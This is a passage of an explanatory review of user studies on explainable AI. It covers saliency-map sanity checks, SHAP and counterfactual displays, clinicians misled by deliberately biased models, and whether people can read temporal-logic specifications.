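A meta-analysis can show whether any of this affects joint performance across many tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' $g$, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. Values of about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 conventionally count as small, medium and large.

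People working with AI did considerably better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64), but slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g$ = −0.23). Adding an explanation or a confidence score did not significantly change either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to such features and more to how people and AI divide the work.

Displays can change people's behaviour even if they have no average effect on joint accuracy. In the experiments with reviews, they led people to accept more right answers but also more wrong ones, and joint accuracy stayed the same. The meta-analysis did not measure over-reliance separately. It also compared experiments that differed in many ways besides their displays, and their results varied enormously. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of an explanation depends on other features, such as the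 type of AI, but had too few studies to test this.

Whether the person or the AI was more accurate mattered much more. When the AI was more accurate, the two together did worse than the AI alone ($g$ = −0.54). When the person was more accurate, the two together did better than either alone ($g$ = 0.46). In one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks, people detecting fake hotel reviews got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people got 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Indiscriminate agreement with the AI could explain why people improved on hotel reviews, but not why they improved on birds, because siding at random with a less accurate partner would have lowered their scores. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

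## What displays leave out and whether users notice

A display can give people false beliefs about a model even if it never leads them to accept a wrong answer. Suppose a saliency map highlights the tower in a photograph of a lighthouse. A user may conclude that the classifier always looks for towers, which a map of one photograph can't show. The map may also be false, if its method would have highlighted the tower whatever the classifier did. Even an accurate map can miss a flaw that shows up only in other photographs. A more faithful method would correct the false map, but it wouldn't solve the other two problems.

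### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people recognise the limits of accurate explanations. The study used two transparent models, a decision tree and a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features), so that no explanation could misrepresent the model. The models used up to seven measurements, such as age, blood glucose and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. The 200 participants were online workers in the UK, and 79% had little or no knowledge of machine learning.

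Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each. One statement was true or false according to the explanation. The other was about something the explanation left out, so the right answer was "cannot infer".

| Explanation | What it showed | Right about what it contained | Right about what it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | How one person's prediction changes with two of the features | 85% | about 24% |
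| Feature importance | A bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature overall | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | A small change that would flip one person's prediction | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | The tree or the equation | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures come from the paper's regression coefficients. With three possible answers, guessing would be right 33% of the time, and people did worse than that with three of the four explanations. Many accepted or rejected the claim that a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk, although the bar chart showed only the size of each feature's influence, not its direction. Many also judged whether the two features on a decision surface were the most influential of the seven, although Xuan and colleagues had picked those two at random from the features the model used.

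People couldn't rely on their confidence to detect these mistakes. With the bar chart and with the model itself, those who drew an unsupported conclusion were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't draw one. When the statement was about something the explanation did contain, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly.

Participants found the bar charts and decision surfaces easiest to understand, and Xuan and colleagues conclude that the most comprehensible explanations are also the most open to misinterpretation. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it appears because it depends mostly on the counterfactuals. The model itself was the hardest to understand, yet people weren't significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the two easy displays. People who found the counterfactuals confusing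 may also have chosen "cannot infer" for both statements, which would lower their score for understanding and raise their score for recognising limits. The less confident participants chose that answer only slightly more often than average, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. There is much stronger evidence that, for all four kinds of explanation, people were better at understanding what was shown than at noticing what was left out.

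Psychologists call a related tendency the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand something far more deeply than they do. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for it in people who saw feature attributions for single cases. These people overestimated how much they had learned and inferred general rules about the model from one case. In the earlier loan example, the refused applicant's debts had a Shapley value of −7/24, but if the same applicant had a guarantor, the model would approve the loan with or without the debts. A user who saw only the Shapley value could easily conclude that debts always count against an applicant.

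People may also mistake an explanation of the model for an explanation of the world. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on decision aids for clinicians, warns that doctors may assume a feature causes an illness when the model has only found a correlation. If a model relies on a blood test to predict a complication, changing the test result would change the prediction but might not help the patient.

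Xuan and colleagues consider it impractical to list everything each explanation leaves out, because the list would be so long. They suggest combining explanations that cover each other's omissions, such as a counterfactual with a chart of feature importance. They didn't test this, and the chart was among the explanations that people over-interpreted most, so a combination might prevent one mistake but cause another.

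### Maps that barely depend on the model

An edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a picture, can produce output that looks much like a saliency map, even though it doesn't use a classifier. The two can look alike because one would expect a bird classifier to find its evidence along the bird's outline. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a saliency method reveals any more about the classifier than an edge detector does.

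The first test compares a trained network's saliency map before and after replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working down. If the map hardly changes, it can't have depended much on what the network learned. The second test compares the maps of a network trained on correctly labelled images with those of a network trained on images with shuffled labels. The network trained on shuffled labels can memorise them (over 95% of them in the experiments), but it does no better than guessing on new images.

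Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which gets its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation, also failed.

Other methods gave a mixed result. One of them multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, so that pixel $i$ gets the score

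$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}$$

where $s$ is the network's score for the label. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, $x_i$ is zero for every background pixel, so the background scores zero with any network, trained or not. Only the digit can light up. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers, the ranking of the pixels by signed score lost all resemblance to the original almost immediately, because positive and negative scores had changed places. But the outline of the object remained visible. An analyst who judged the maps by eye could easily take one from a network trained on shuffled labels for a genuine explanation.

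*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* reached a compatible result in 2021. It left out the multiplication by pixel values and found that every method that didn't alter the gradients during backpropagation was sensitive to randomizing the network's weights.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can decide the outcome. If a picture contains a single centred object, even an untrained network may respond mainly to it. The maps before and after randomisation will then look alike, although both are accurate. To avoid this, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a particular group. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test, because it highlighted just the espresso with the trained network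 but both photographs with an untrained one.

The objection is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't help users much. Most people look at maps of ordinary photographs. If a map of such a photograph would look the same with an untrained network, users can learn little from it about the network they are using, whichever of the two explanations is right.

Yona and Greenfeld also think the test may be too easy to pass. A map that coloured the *least* important pixels red would change with the weights and pass, even though it would be exactly wrong. Researchers sometimes treat a pass as stronger evidence than it is. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found little similarity between its maps before and after randomisation. It took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the model.

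Like saliency maps, SHAP can misrepresent a model, for example by giving a score of zero to the one feature that determined the output. Users see only the finished image or chart and cannot randomise the model's weights to test it.

### Flaws that an accurate map doesn't reveal

In the husky and wolf experiment, saliency maps led nearly all the students to mention the snow. But the snow was visible in the photographs, and the students already knew that models can pick up misleading patterns. An engineer inspecting a new model may have neither advantage.

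Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this harder situation with models that they had deliberately made faulty. One model estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. In its training images, every X-ray from before puberty had a hospital tag in it. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on its cue, the researchers added the cue to images that the model had put in other classes, and measured how often its answer changed to the class $j$ that went with the cue:

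$$P\bigl(f(x \text{ with cue}) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time and sound if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

They then compared saliency maps using a measure of visual similarity on which values of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. An ideal map of a faulty model would highlight only the tag. The results for the hand X-rays were:

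| Maps compared | Three gradient methods | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound models on untagged images | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

The first row is encouraging, since the maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it. In the second row, however, the maps also partly highlighted the tag when the model ignored it, so a user could wrongly conclude that a sound model relied on the tag. The last row covers cases where nobody has a tagged image. Except with Guided Backpropagation, the two models' maps differed a good deal, but an engineer usually has only one model and nothing to compare it with. A map of an untagged X-ray also can't highlight the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the reliance on a blurred background,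 even on images that had one.

In the second half of the study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a model before. Some received a warning that the model might rely on a misleading cue. The table gives the median ratings.

| | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning |
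|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that, without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the faulty model. However, people who saw saliency maps gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 and the sound one a median of 4, whereas people without explanations gave both a median of 4. The maps seem to have made people hesitate about the faulty model without giving them enough reason to reject it.

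Only the concept scores, combined with a warning, brought the median below the middle of the scale. These scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses to test, such as "striped pattern". They work well for confirming a suspicion but can't reveal a cue the user hasn't thought to test. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives more reason to hope that some explanations can reveal unknown cues, but it evaluates the explanation methods themselves, and people may miss a difference that a calculation can detect.

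### A biased model and 457 clinicians

Even when a map plainly highlights the wrong thing, professionals may not act on it. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

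Each clinician judged two patients without help and then six with a model's predictions. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps. For the biased models, these highlighted features unrelated to the illness, such as low bone density, a sign of age. Jabbour told the news outlet The Hospitalist that the team had meant the errors to be obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them.

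The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 14.2 points lower with the biased model than with the accurate one when they saw no heat maps, and 13.5 points lower when they did. The heat maps therefore barely reduced the harm from the biased model. Without them, most of the drop came from clinicians diagnosing illnesses that patients didn't have, and the maps did little to prevent this.

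Jabbour's account is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies. Someone who sees the collarbones highlighted has to work out that the model is responding to bone density, that bone density reflects age, and that the "pneumonia" score is therefore mostly an age score, and then set the score aside. A display that stated "this prediction depends mainly on the patient's age" would make the first steps unnecessary, but the trial didn't include one. The trial was also an online survey whose participants were younger than clinicians in general, so behaviour on a ward might differ.

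The small benefit of the maps with the accurate model fits other evidence. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The additional gain from the map was not statistically significant.

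### How a calibrated score can hide a bad reason

Nothing in the definition of calibration refers to a model's reasons, so a model can be perfectly calibrated for reasons that nobody would accept.

Badgeley and colleagues (2019), whom Adebayo and colleagues cite, found that a model for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner that had taken the X-ray. A model that used only the scanner type, and nothing about the patient's bones, could still give probabilities that exactly match the outcomes. For example, 80% of the patients sent to scanner A might have a fracture, perhaps because it is next to the emergency department, compared with 10% of those sent to scanner B. The probabilities would match these rates if the model gave every patient from scanner A an 80% probability of a fracture and every patient from scanner B a 10% probability.

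Now suppose scanner B breaks down and everyone goes to scanner A. The patients are the same as before, so 45% still have a fracture, but the model gives every patient an 80% probability. The score is now 35 points too high, and nothing on the screen has changed. The hospital could discover the problem by comparing new scores with new diagnoses, but only after doctors had used the faulty scores for a while. A heat map might not reveal the problem either if the scanner affects the look of the whole image.

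The flaw is easier to see when the features have names. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large number of hospital records. In this model, a priest's visit was a strong sign that a patient would soon die. As long as priests visit the dying, this cue is informative and the scores may be well calibrated. If visiting habits change, the model could misjudge patients' chances, and doctors might act too late or treat them unnecessarily. A bar chart that listed "priest's visit" among the top features would alert almost any doctor to this risk, but a score of 90% would not.

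### What a person contesting a decision needs

Someone who wants to challenge a loan refusal has to find a specific fault, such as a debt the bank has on file that the applicant has already paid, or an unfair or unlawful criterion in the model. A chart that gives "debts" a large negative score shows that debts counted against the applicant, but not which debts the bank had on file or why they should count so much.

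In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked nine experts in European data protection law to judge explanations through a questionnaire, and held six follow-up interviews. The experts took the role of a bank's legal adviser and reviewed explanations of two refusals, one in which the model had correctly identified a high-risk applicant and one in which it was mistaken. Each expert saw a SHAP chart of the model's overall behaviour and two of three explanations of the individual decision: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals, or a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for how to get approval.

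The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods complied with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The experts thought compliance depended largely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights. Their answers also differed little between the correct refusal and the mistaken one. This suggests that a method with an explicit definition, such as a counterfactual, doesn't automatically give an applicant grounds for an appeal. It doesn't prove that the explanations hide mistakes, because the study had only nine participants, who judged from the bank's side. The bank also chooses what to show, and may have an interest in revealing less.

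The GDPR does not clearly give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits them, people can request human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An explicit right to an explanation appears only in the regulation's introductory recitals, and lawyers disagree about its force. State and colleagues argue that the right to contest a decision requires an explanation anyway, because nobody can effectively challenge a decision without knowing its reasons, logic and normative basis.

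In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) points out that a doctor normally makes the final decision in medicine, so Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply. The human oversight that should protect patients can therefore weaken their claim to an explanation. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024 with obligations phased in through 2027, goes further and requires clear and meaningful explanations of decisions that high-risk systems have influenced. Neither law specifies what makes an explanation meaningful. Ankolekar describes a radiologist whose screen shows a heat map and an 87% probability of cancer, but who can't answer when her patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer.

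Ankolekar would judge an explanation by whether patients can use it. After the appointment, they should know what the system recommends, what its confidence means in practice, where it is known to perform poorly and what the alternatives are. An explanation for refused borrowers would need a different test, such as whether they can find a wrong entry in their file or name the criterion they object to. The legal experts assessed whether the explanations seemed adequate for such purposes, but no applicant tried to use one to win an appeal.

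## Does the explanation method matter, or its presentation?

The data protection experts saw SHAP values in a chart and counterfactuals in a table. If they had found one much clearer, it would have been impossible to tell whether the method or the layout was the reason. The comparisons of text with heat maps on skin photographs and chest X-rays have the same problem.

### Varying method and format separately

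The remedy is to show every method in every format, with each combination going to different people or to the same people in random order. Suppose two methods, A and B, produce these rates of correct answers in a test of understanding:

| | Chart | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60% | 70% |
| Method B | 58% | 68% |

Text adds 10 points with either method, and method A adds 2 points in either format. An experiment that compared only A as text with B as a chart would find a gap of 12 points, and its designers might credit all of it to method A. With all four combinations, if $y$ is the rate of correct answers, the effect of the method is

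$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(y_{A,\text{chart}} - y_{B,\text{chart}}) + (y_{A,\text{text}} - y_{B,\text{text}})\bigr]$$

If the two differences in round brackets are unequal, a method's benefit depends on its format, so a single ranking of methods would be misleading.

*Explainability for Machine Learning Models* (Delaunay, 2024) treats the explanation technique and its representation as separate influences on users. The full design presents each of three techniques (feature attributions, rules and counterfactuals) in both graphical and textual form, making six combinations. This requires a common way of drawing and phrasing all three, and not every method fits every format.

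### A preference for text

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, ran into this difficulty with QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. In an earlier experiment, a chart of the algorithm's weights had not increased family doctors' trust in it. The new study compared SHAP with a simpler attribution method, Occlusion-1. Both measure a patient against a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex. Occlusion-1 resets one feature at a time to the healthy person's value and records how far the predicted risk $f$ falls:

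$$e_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ reset})$$

One fictional patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, loss of appetite and difficulty swallowing, has a predicted risk of 31.9%. Without the difficulty swallowing, her risk would be 1.1%, which gives that symptom a score of 30.8 points. Her age scores 28.7 and her indigestion 22.1. Her six scores add up to 108 points, far more than her total risk, because removing any one factor removes much of their joint effect. Her SHAP values would add up to the difference between her risk and the healthy person's, but none of them shows what her risk would be without a particular symptom.

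Ninety-four members of the public and 69 medical students saw SHAP bar charts for two patients. For two other patients, half the participants saw Occlusion-1 as a bar chart, and half saw the same numbers as a list of short statements. All participants rated their own understanding from 0 to 10.

| Self-rated understanding | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.6 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
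| Medical students | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.7 |

When the text and chart versions of Occlusion-1 were combined, both groups felt they understood it significantly better than SHAP, by about half a point. Among the public, this advantage came entirely from the text, since the two methods' charts did equally well. Rago and colleagues conclude that a preference for text may explain the whole result. That fits the public's ratings but not those of the students, who rated the text no higher than the Occlusion-1 chart and trusted that chart significantly more than the SHAP chart. Students also felt they understood the Occlusion-1 chart better than the SHAP chart, though not significantly (p = 0.09), so they may have partly preferred the simpler method itself.

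Rago and colleagues didn't show any group SHAP as text because they could not find a short, honest way to put its averages over many combinations of features into words. The experiment therefore can't show whether text would have helped SHAP as much. This difficulty also suggests that method and format are not fully independent, since a method that is hard to put into words is at a disadvantage when users prefer text.

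A separate test measured whether people knew what the percentages meant. Just after seeing a screen that explained them, participants had to pick the correct definition from four options. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and only the students judging Occlusion-1 did reliably better, at roughly 39%. Neither the public nor the students did significantly better with one method than with the other. Most participants could still identify the most important feature by finding the longest bar, with 72% of the public and 86% of the students naming it correctly for at least three of the four patients.

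The definition test combined the chart and text versions of Occlusion-1, so we can't tell from it whether the people who felt they understood the text better really did. Rago and colleagues cite two studies that give reason to doubt it. In one, lay users preferred visual explanations but misread them more often than text. The other found no correlation between self-reported understanding and the effect of explanations on behaviour.

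### Three charts of the same values

In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) changed only the format of the explanation. They drew the SHAP values for a model of Boston house prices in the three ways the SHAP software offers. A bar chart gives each feature its own bar. A waterfall plot places the bars end to end, from the average price to the predicted one. A force plot puts all the bars on a single line, where the features that raise the price seem to push against those that lower it.

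In the first of two experiments, 267 people with at least a bachelor's degree answered nine questions about each of two plots. Some questions asked which features mattered most, some whether a feature raised or lowered the price, and some what several features did together. The coefficients in the paper imply roughly these rates of correct answers for a typical participant:

| Type of question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
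|---|---|---|---|
| Most important features | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction of influence | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Combined effect | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The waterfall plot shows explicitly that the values add up, but it was not significantly better than the bar chart overall. It had a small advantage on the harder questions, but only when people saw it second. The force plot was worse, mainly for people who saw it first. People who had already used another plot did about as well with the force plot as with the others, so unfamiliarity may explain much of the problem. Tidier versions of the waterfall and force plots brought no clear improvement in a second experiment with 279 people.

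People's ratings broadly agreed with their scores here. They found the force plot less informative, and those who rated a plot as more informative tended to answer more questions correctly. However, across both experiments, people who reported knowing more about AI found the plots more informative but scored slightly worse.

The difference between the plots was small compared with a mistake that people made with all of them. When asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased, 91% answered that it would rise or fall. SHAP values don't contain this information, so a better chart of them can't correct the mistake. A positive value for the number of rooms means that this house's number of rooms raised the prediction above the average, but the model might still predict a lower price with one more room. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense,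 for example that more crime makes houses cheaper.

### Different values in the same chart

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reports the opposite experiment, which kept the interface fixed and compared eight variants of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in missing features. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions about whether a case, such as a card payment or a loan application, was risky. They always saw the model's risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four most influential features and a few short phrases generated from the chart.

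The table shows odds ratios for five of the variants. For accuracy and confidence, a value above 1 means an increase compared with no explanation. For clarity ratings, it means people called the explanation clear more often than average.

| How the variant fills in missing features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| With values typical of similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
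| With values that would change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| With values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| With zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

The first three variants clearly raised people's confidence in their decisions, but none of the eight significantly changed accuracy. The choice of method therefore mattered only to how people felt. The variant that people found clearest was not one of those three. The variant that fills in zeros did best on a deletion test of faithfulness, yet people found it the most confusing.

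The paper warns that such explanations may encourage automation bias. The concern is reasonable, but higher confidence doesn't necessarily mean over-reliance, and the paper doesn't report how often people accepted wrong predictions. The accuracy figures are also imprecise. For the clearest variant, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth in the odds of a correct decision to a rise of about three quarters.

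### A chart of random numbers

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, went further and gave some people a chart with no information in it. They asked 796 online workers to compare pairs of models that predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings, and to pick the one that would be more accurate on new listings. In each pair, one model had learned from listings in New York and the other from listings in Los Angeles. The New York model was always the right choice because the new listings were also from New York.

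For each model, workers saw its prediction for one listing, how far off that prediction was, and a bar chart of the most important features. The bars showed SHAP values, the weights of a simple linear model (ridge or lasso), or random numbers as a placebo. All the charts had the same design. Some workers saw models with 19 numeric features, and others saw models with eight more features, mostly categories such as the type of room.

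| Correct choices | 19 features | 27 features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP values | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Overall, the placebo did as well as the two sets of real weights. Dinu and colleagues suspect that workers shown the placebo simply chose the model with the smaller error on the listing in front of them, although the instructions warned against this. That strategy would have picked the right model in five of ten cases with 19 features and six of ten with 27, which almost exactly matches the placebo groups' results. Without the placebo, a researcher might have taken the 60.2% as evidence that the charts helped. With 27 features, the ridge weights led to fewer correct choices than random numbers did, so a real explanation can apparently distract people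 from a more useful clue.

The comparison favoured SHAP, which got a much better result. Each method had its own pair of models, and the SHAP pair differed most in quality. With 27 features, SHAP's New York model had a test score of 0.65 and its Los Angeles model 0.29, compared with 0.61 and 0.46 for the ridge pair. The worse SHAP model may have been easier to spot with any explanation method. With 19 features, the two ridge models were almost equally accurate (0.448 and 0.440), so there was little difference to detect.

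Every worker saw a chart, so the experiment can't show whether a meaningless chart is better or worse than none. The study of huskies, leaves and foxes compared fake saliency maps with no map, and a fake map was about as useful as none. Meaningless pictures don't seem to improve understanding, but without a placebo, researchers can easily credit an explanation with what people worked out from the rest of the screen.

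### LIME and SHAP near a decision boundary

LIME and SHAP, the two best-known attribution tools, differ in both method and appearance. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) compared them in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, a study of 46 people with machine learning experience. LIME was used by 24 participants and SHAP by 22, each with the tool's standard plots. The model classified Boston homes as low, medium or high-priced. The features appeared only as F1 to F5 because people in a trial run had relied on their own ideas about things like crime rates.

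Participants first studied three homes from the low-price class with explanations of the model's predictions, then answered questions about how the features of two new homes affected the prediction. One new home was a clear case for the model, and the other was close to the *decision boundary*, where a small change in the input changes the predicted class. With SHAP, the average score fell from 8.2 points on the clear case to 5.5 near the boundary. With LIME, the averages were 5.4 and 6.0, which did not differ significantly. SHAP's advantage disappeared in the kind of case where users most need to understand the model, although one home of each kind is weak evidence for a general rule.

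Next, participants had to predict the model's output for two homes that it had put in the wrong class. They were right in 15 of 44 attempts with SHAP and 20 of 48 with LIME, not much better than the one in three expected from guessing. After seeing further explanations of misclassified and borderline examples, they were right in 23 of 44 attempts with SHAP and 31 of 48 with LIME. LIME users did better on an overall score that also included questions about single features, but the number of correct predictions did not differ significantly between the tools. Jalali and colleagues recommend showing people misclassified and borderline examples. The advice is sensible, but the test used the same two homes both times, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

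Part of the difference between the tools probably came from how they draw their results. LIME's plots include ranges, such as F1 between 0.26 and 0.36, which gave people a threshold to apply to the next home. SHAP's plots changed scale from one example to the next, although a designer could keep the scale constant without changing the SHAP values. Because the scale changed, a long bar could stand for a tiny contribution, and several participants said this had misled them.

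Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. Of 20 participants asked which of the first two new homes had been harder, 15 named the clear case. None of those 15 had answered the questions about the borderline home correctly.

### Counterfactuals with a range of values

Changing the kind of explanation might matter more than changing how its scores are computed or drawn. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model of Dutch house prices and 236 online workers. One group saw no explanation, and a second saw SHAP values. A third saw ordinary counterfactuals, which gave one set of changes that would lower the predicted price by €50,000. The fourth saw *interval counterfactuals*, which gave a range for each feature instead of an exact value, such as a living area of 90 to 100 square metres instead of 95. The study also randomly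 assigned each person to sentences, a table or a picture, so it varied method and format independently.

Participants first estimated the true prices of 20 houses with the model's prediction and any explanation in view. Only the interval group had significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations, by about 0.16 standard deviations, and this result held after adjustment for format. Ordinary counterfactuals and SHAP values produced smaller improvements that could be due to chance (p = 0.08 and p = 0.16).

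Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are superior to the other explanations, but they found no significant differences between the three types. One explanation's result can pass the threshold for significance while another's narrowly misses it, even if the two explanations are equally good. Each of the twelve combinations of condition and format also had only about 20 people, too few to show whether intervals work better in one format than in another.

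In the first part of the experiment, participants estimated house prices with the model's prediction on the screen, so they could reduce their errors by staying closer to a good prediction without understanding the model. The second part was a better test of understanding. Participants saw 20 more houses without the model's prediction and guessed what it would be. After each guess they saw the prediction and the explanation, but no type of explanation made them significantly better at predicting the model.

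In the last part, participants chose for each of 30 houses whether to estimate the price themselves or leave it to the model. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, but only when they could see all the features. Röber and colleagues call this demonstrated trust. Relying on the model was usually sensible, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. But the experiment didn't vary the model's accuracy, so it can't show whether the interval group would also have relied more on a bad model.

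Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, found a sharper contrast between how people rated explanations and how well they decided with them. They asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications with no AI, with an AI's prediction, confidence and stated accuracy, or with all of that plus one of four explanations (similar cases, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals). Feature attributions did not make people's decisions more accurate than the other forms of AI help did. Counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, although people found them less understandable. When the AI was right, people with counterfactuals also followed it more often and found the task less demanding.

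The experiment did not vary format separately, so the wording or layout of the counterfactuals may have contributed to both their benefit and their poor ratings. People followed correct advice more often, but this does not show that they could recognise wrong advice. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people who enjoy demanding mental work and people who don't, which is a further reason not to choose displays by personality. A developer who chose among the four explanations by asking users which was easiest to understand would probably have dropped the counterfactuals, the only explanations that improved users' decisions.

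## Can people use logical explanations?

Advocates of logic-based explanations often assume that people will understand a statement because its meaning is exact. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence of this in 25 papers on temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time. All 25 claimed that people could interpret specifications written in it, but none had tested the claim on anyone except their own authors.

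### Capture the flag in temporal logic

Siu and colleagues ran such a test with signal temporal logic. In this language, G means that a condition holds throughout a stretch of time, and F means that it holds at least once. They quote the following constraint from an earlier paper as a simple case:

$$(\phi_1 \land \phi_2) \lor (\neg\phi_1 \land \phi_3)$$

$$\phi_1 = G_{[470,491]}(z < 1.69), \quad \phi_2 = G_{[473,490]}(v_y \ge 3.31), \quad \phi_3 = F_{[473,491]}(y < 10.54)$$

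In English, there are two ways to satisfy it. In the first, $z$ stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and $v_y$ stays at or above 3.31 from time 473 to 490. In the second, $z$ does not stay below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, and $y$ is below 10.54 at least once between times 473 and 491.

The experiment used constraints on a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to bring a flag home while avoiding the red robots, which never moved. Each of the 62 participants judged 30 pairings of a starting position and a constraint. A constraint was valid if every plan that obeyed it would win. If it was not valid, participants had to say whether no plan could obey it or whether some plans that obeyed it would lose. For example, a constraint that only requires blue to reach the flag and return home is not valid, because a plan could obey it and still run into a red robot on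 the way.

People were right 45% of the time on average. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right 33% of the time, and always answering "valid" would be right about 50% of the time, because half of the constraints were valid. People tended to answer "valid", so they were usually right about valid constraints and usually wrong about constraints that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they had found a winning plan, a habit that would let dangerous rules through in a real safety check.

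Unfamiliar symbols weren't the main obstacle. Some constraints appeared as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. People preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Greater familiarity with formal methods, the use of mathematical logic to specify and check systems, went with somewhat higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.28). But even the 13 participants who knew formal methods were far from reliable, and their confidence was very high and about the same whether they were right or wrong.

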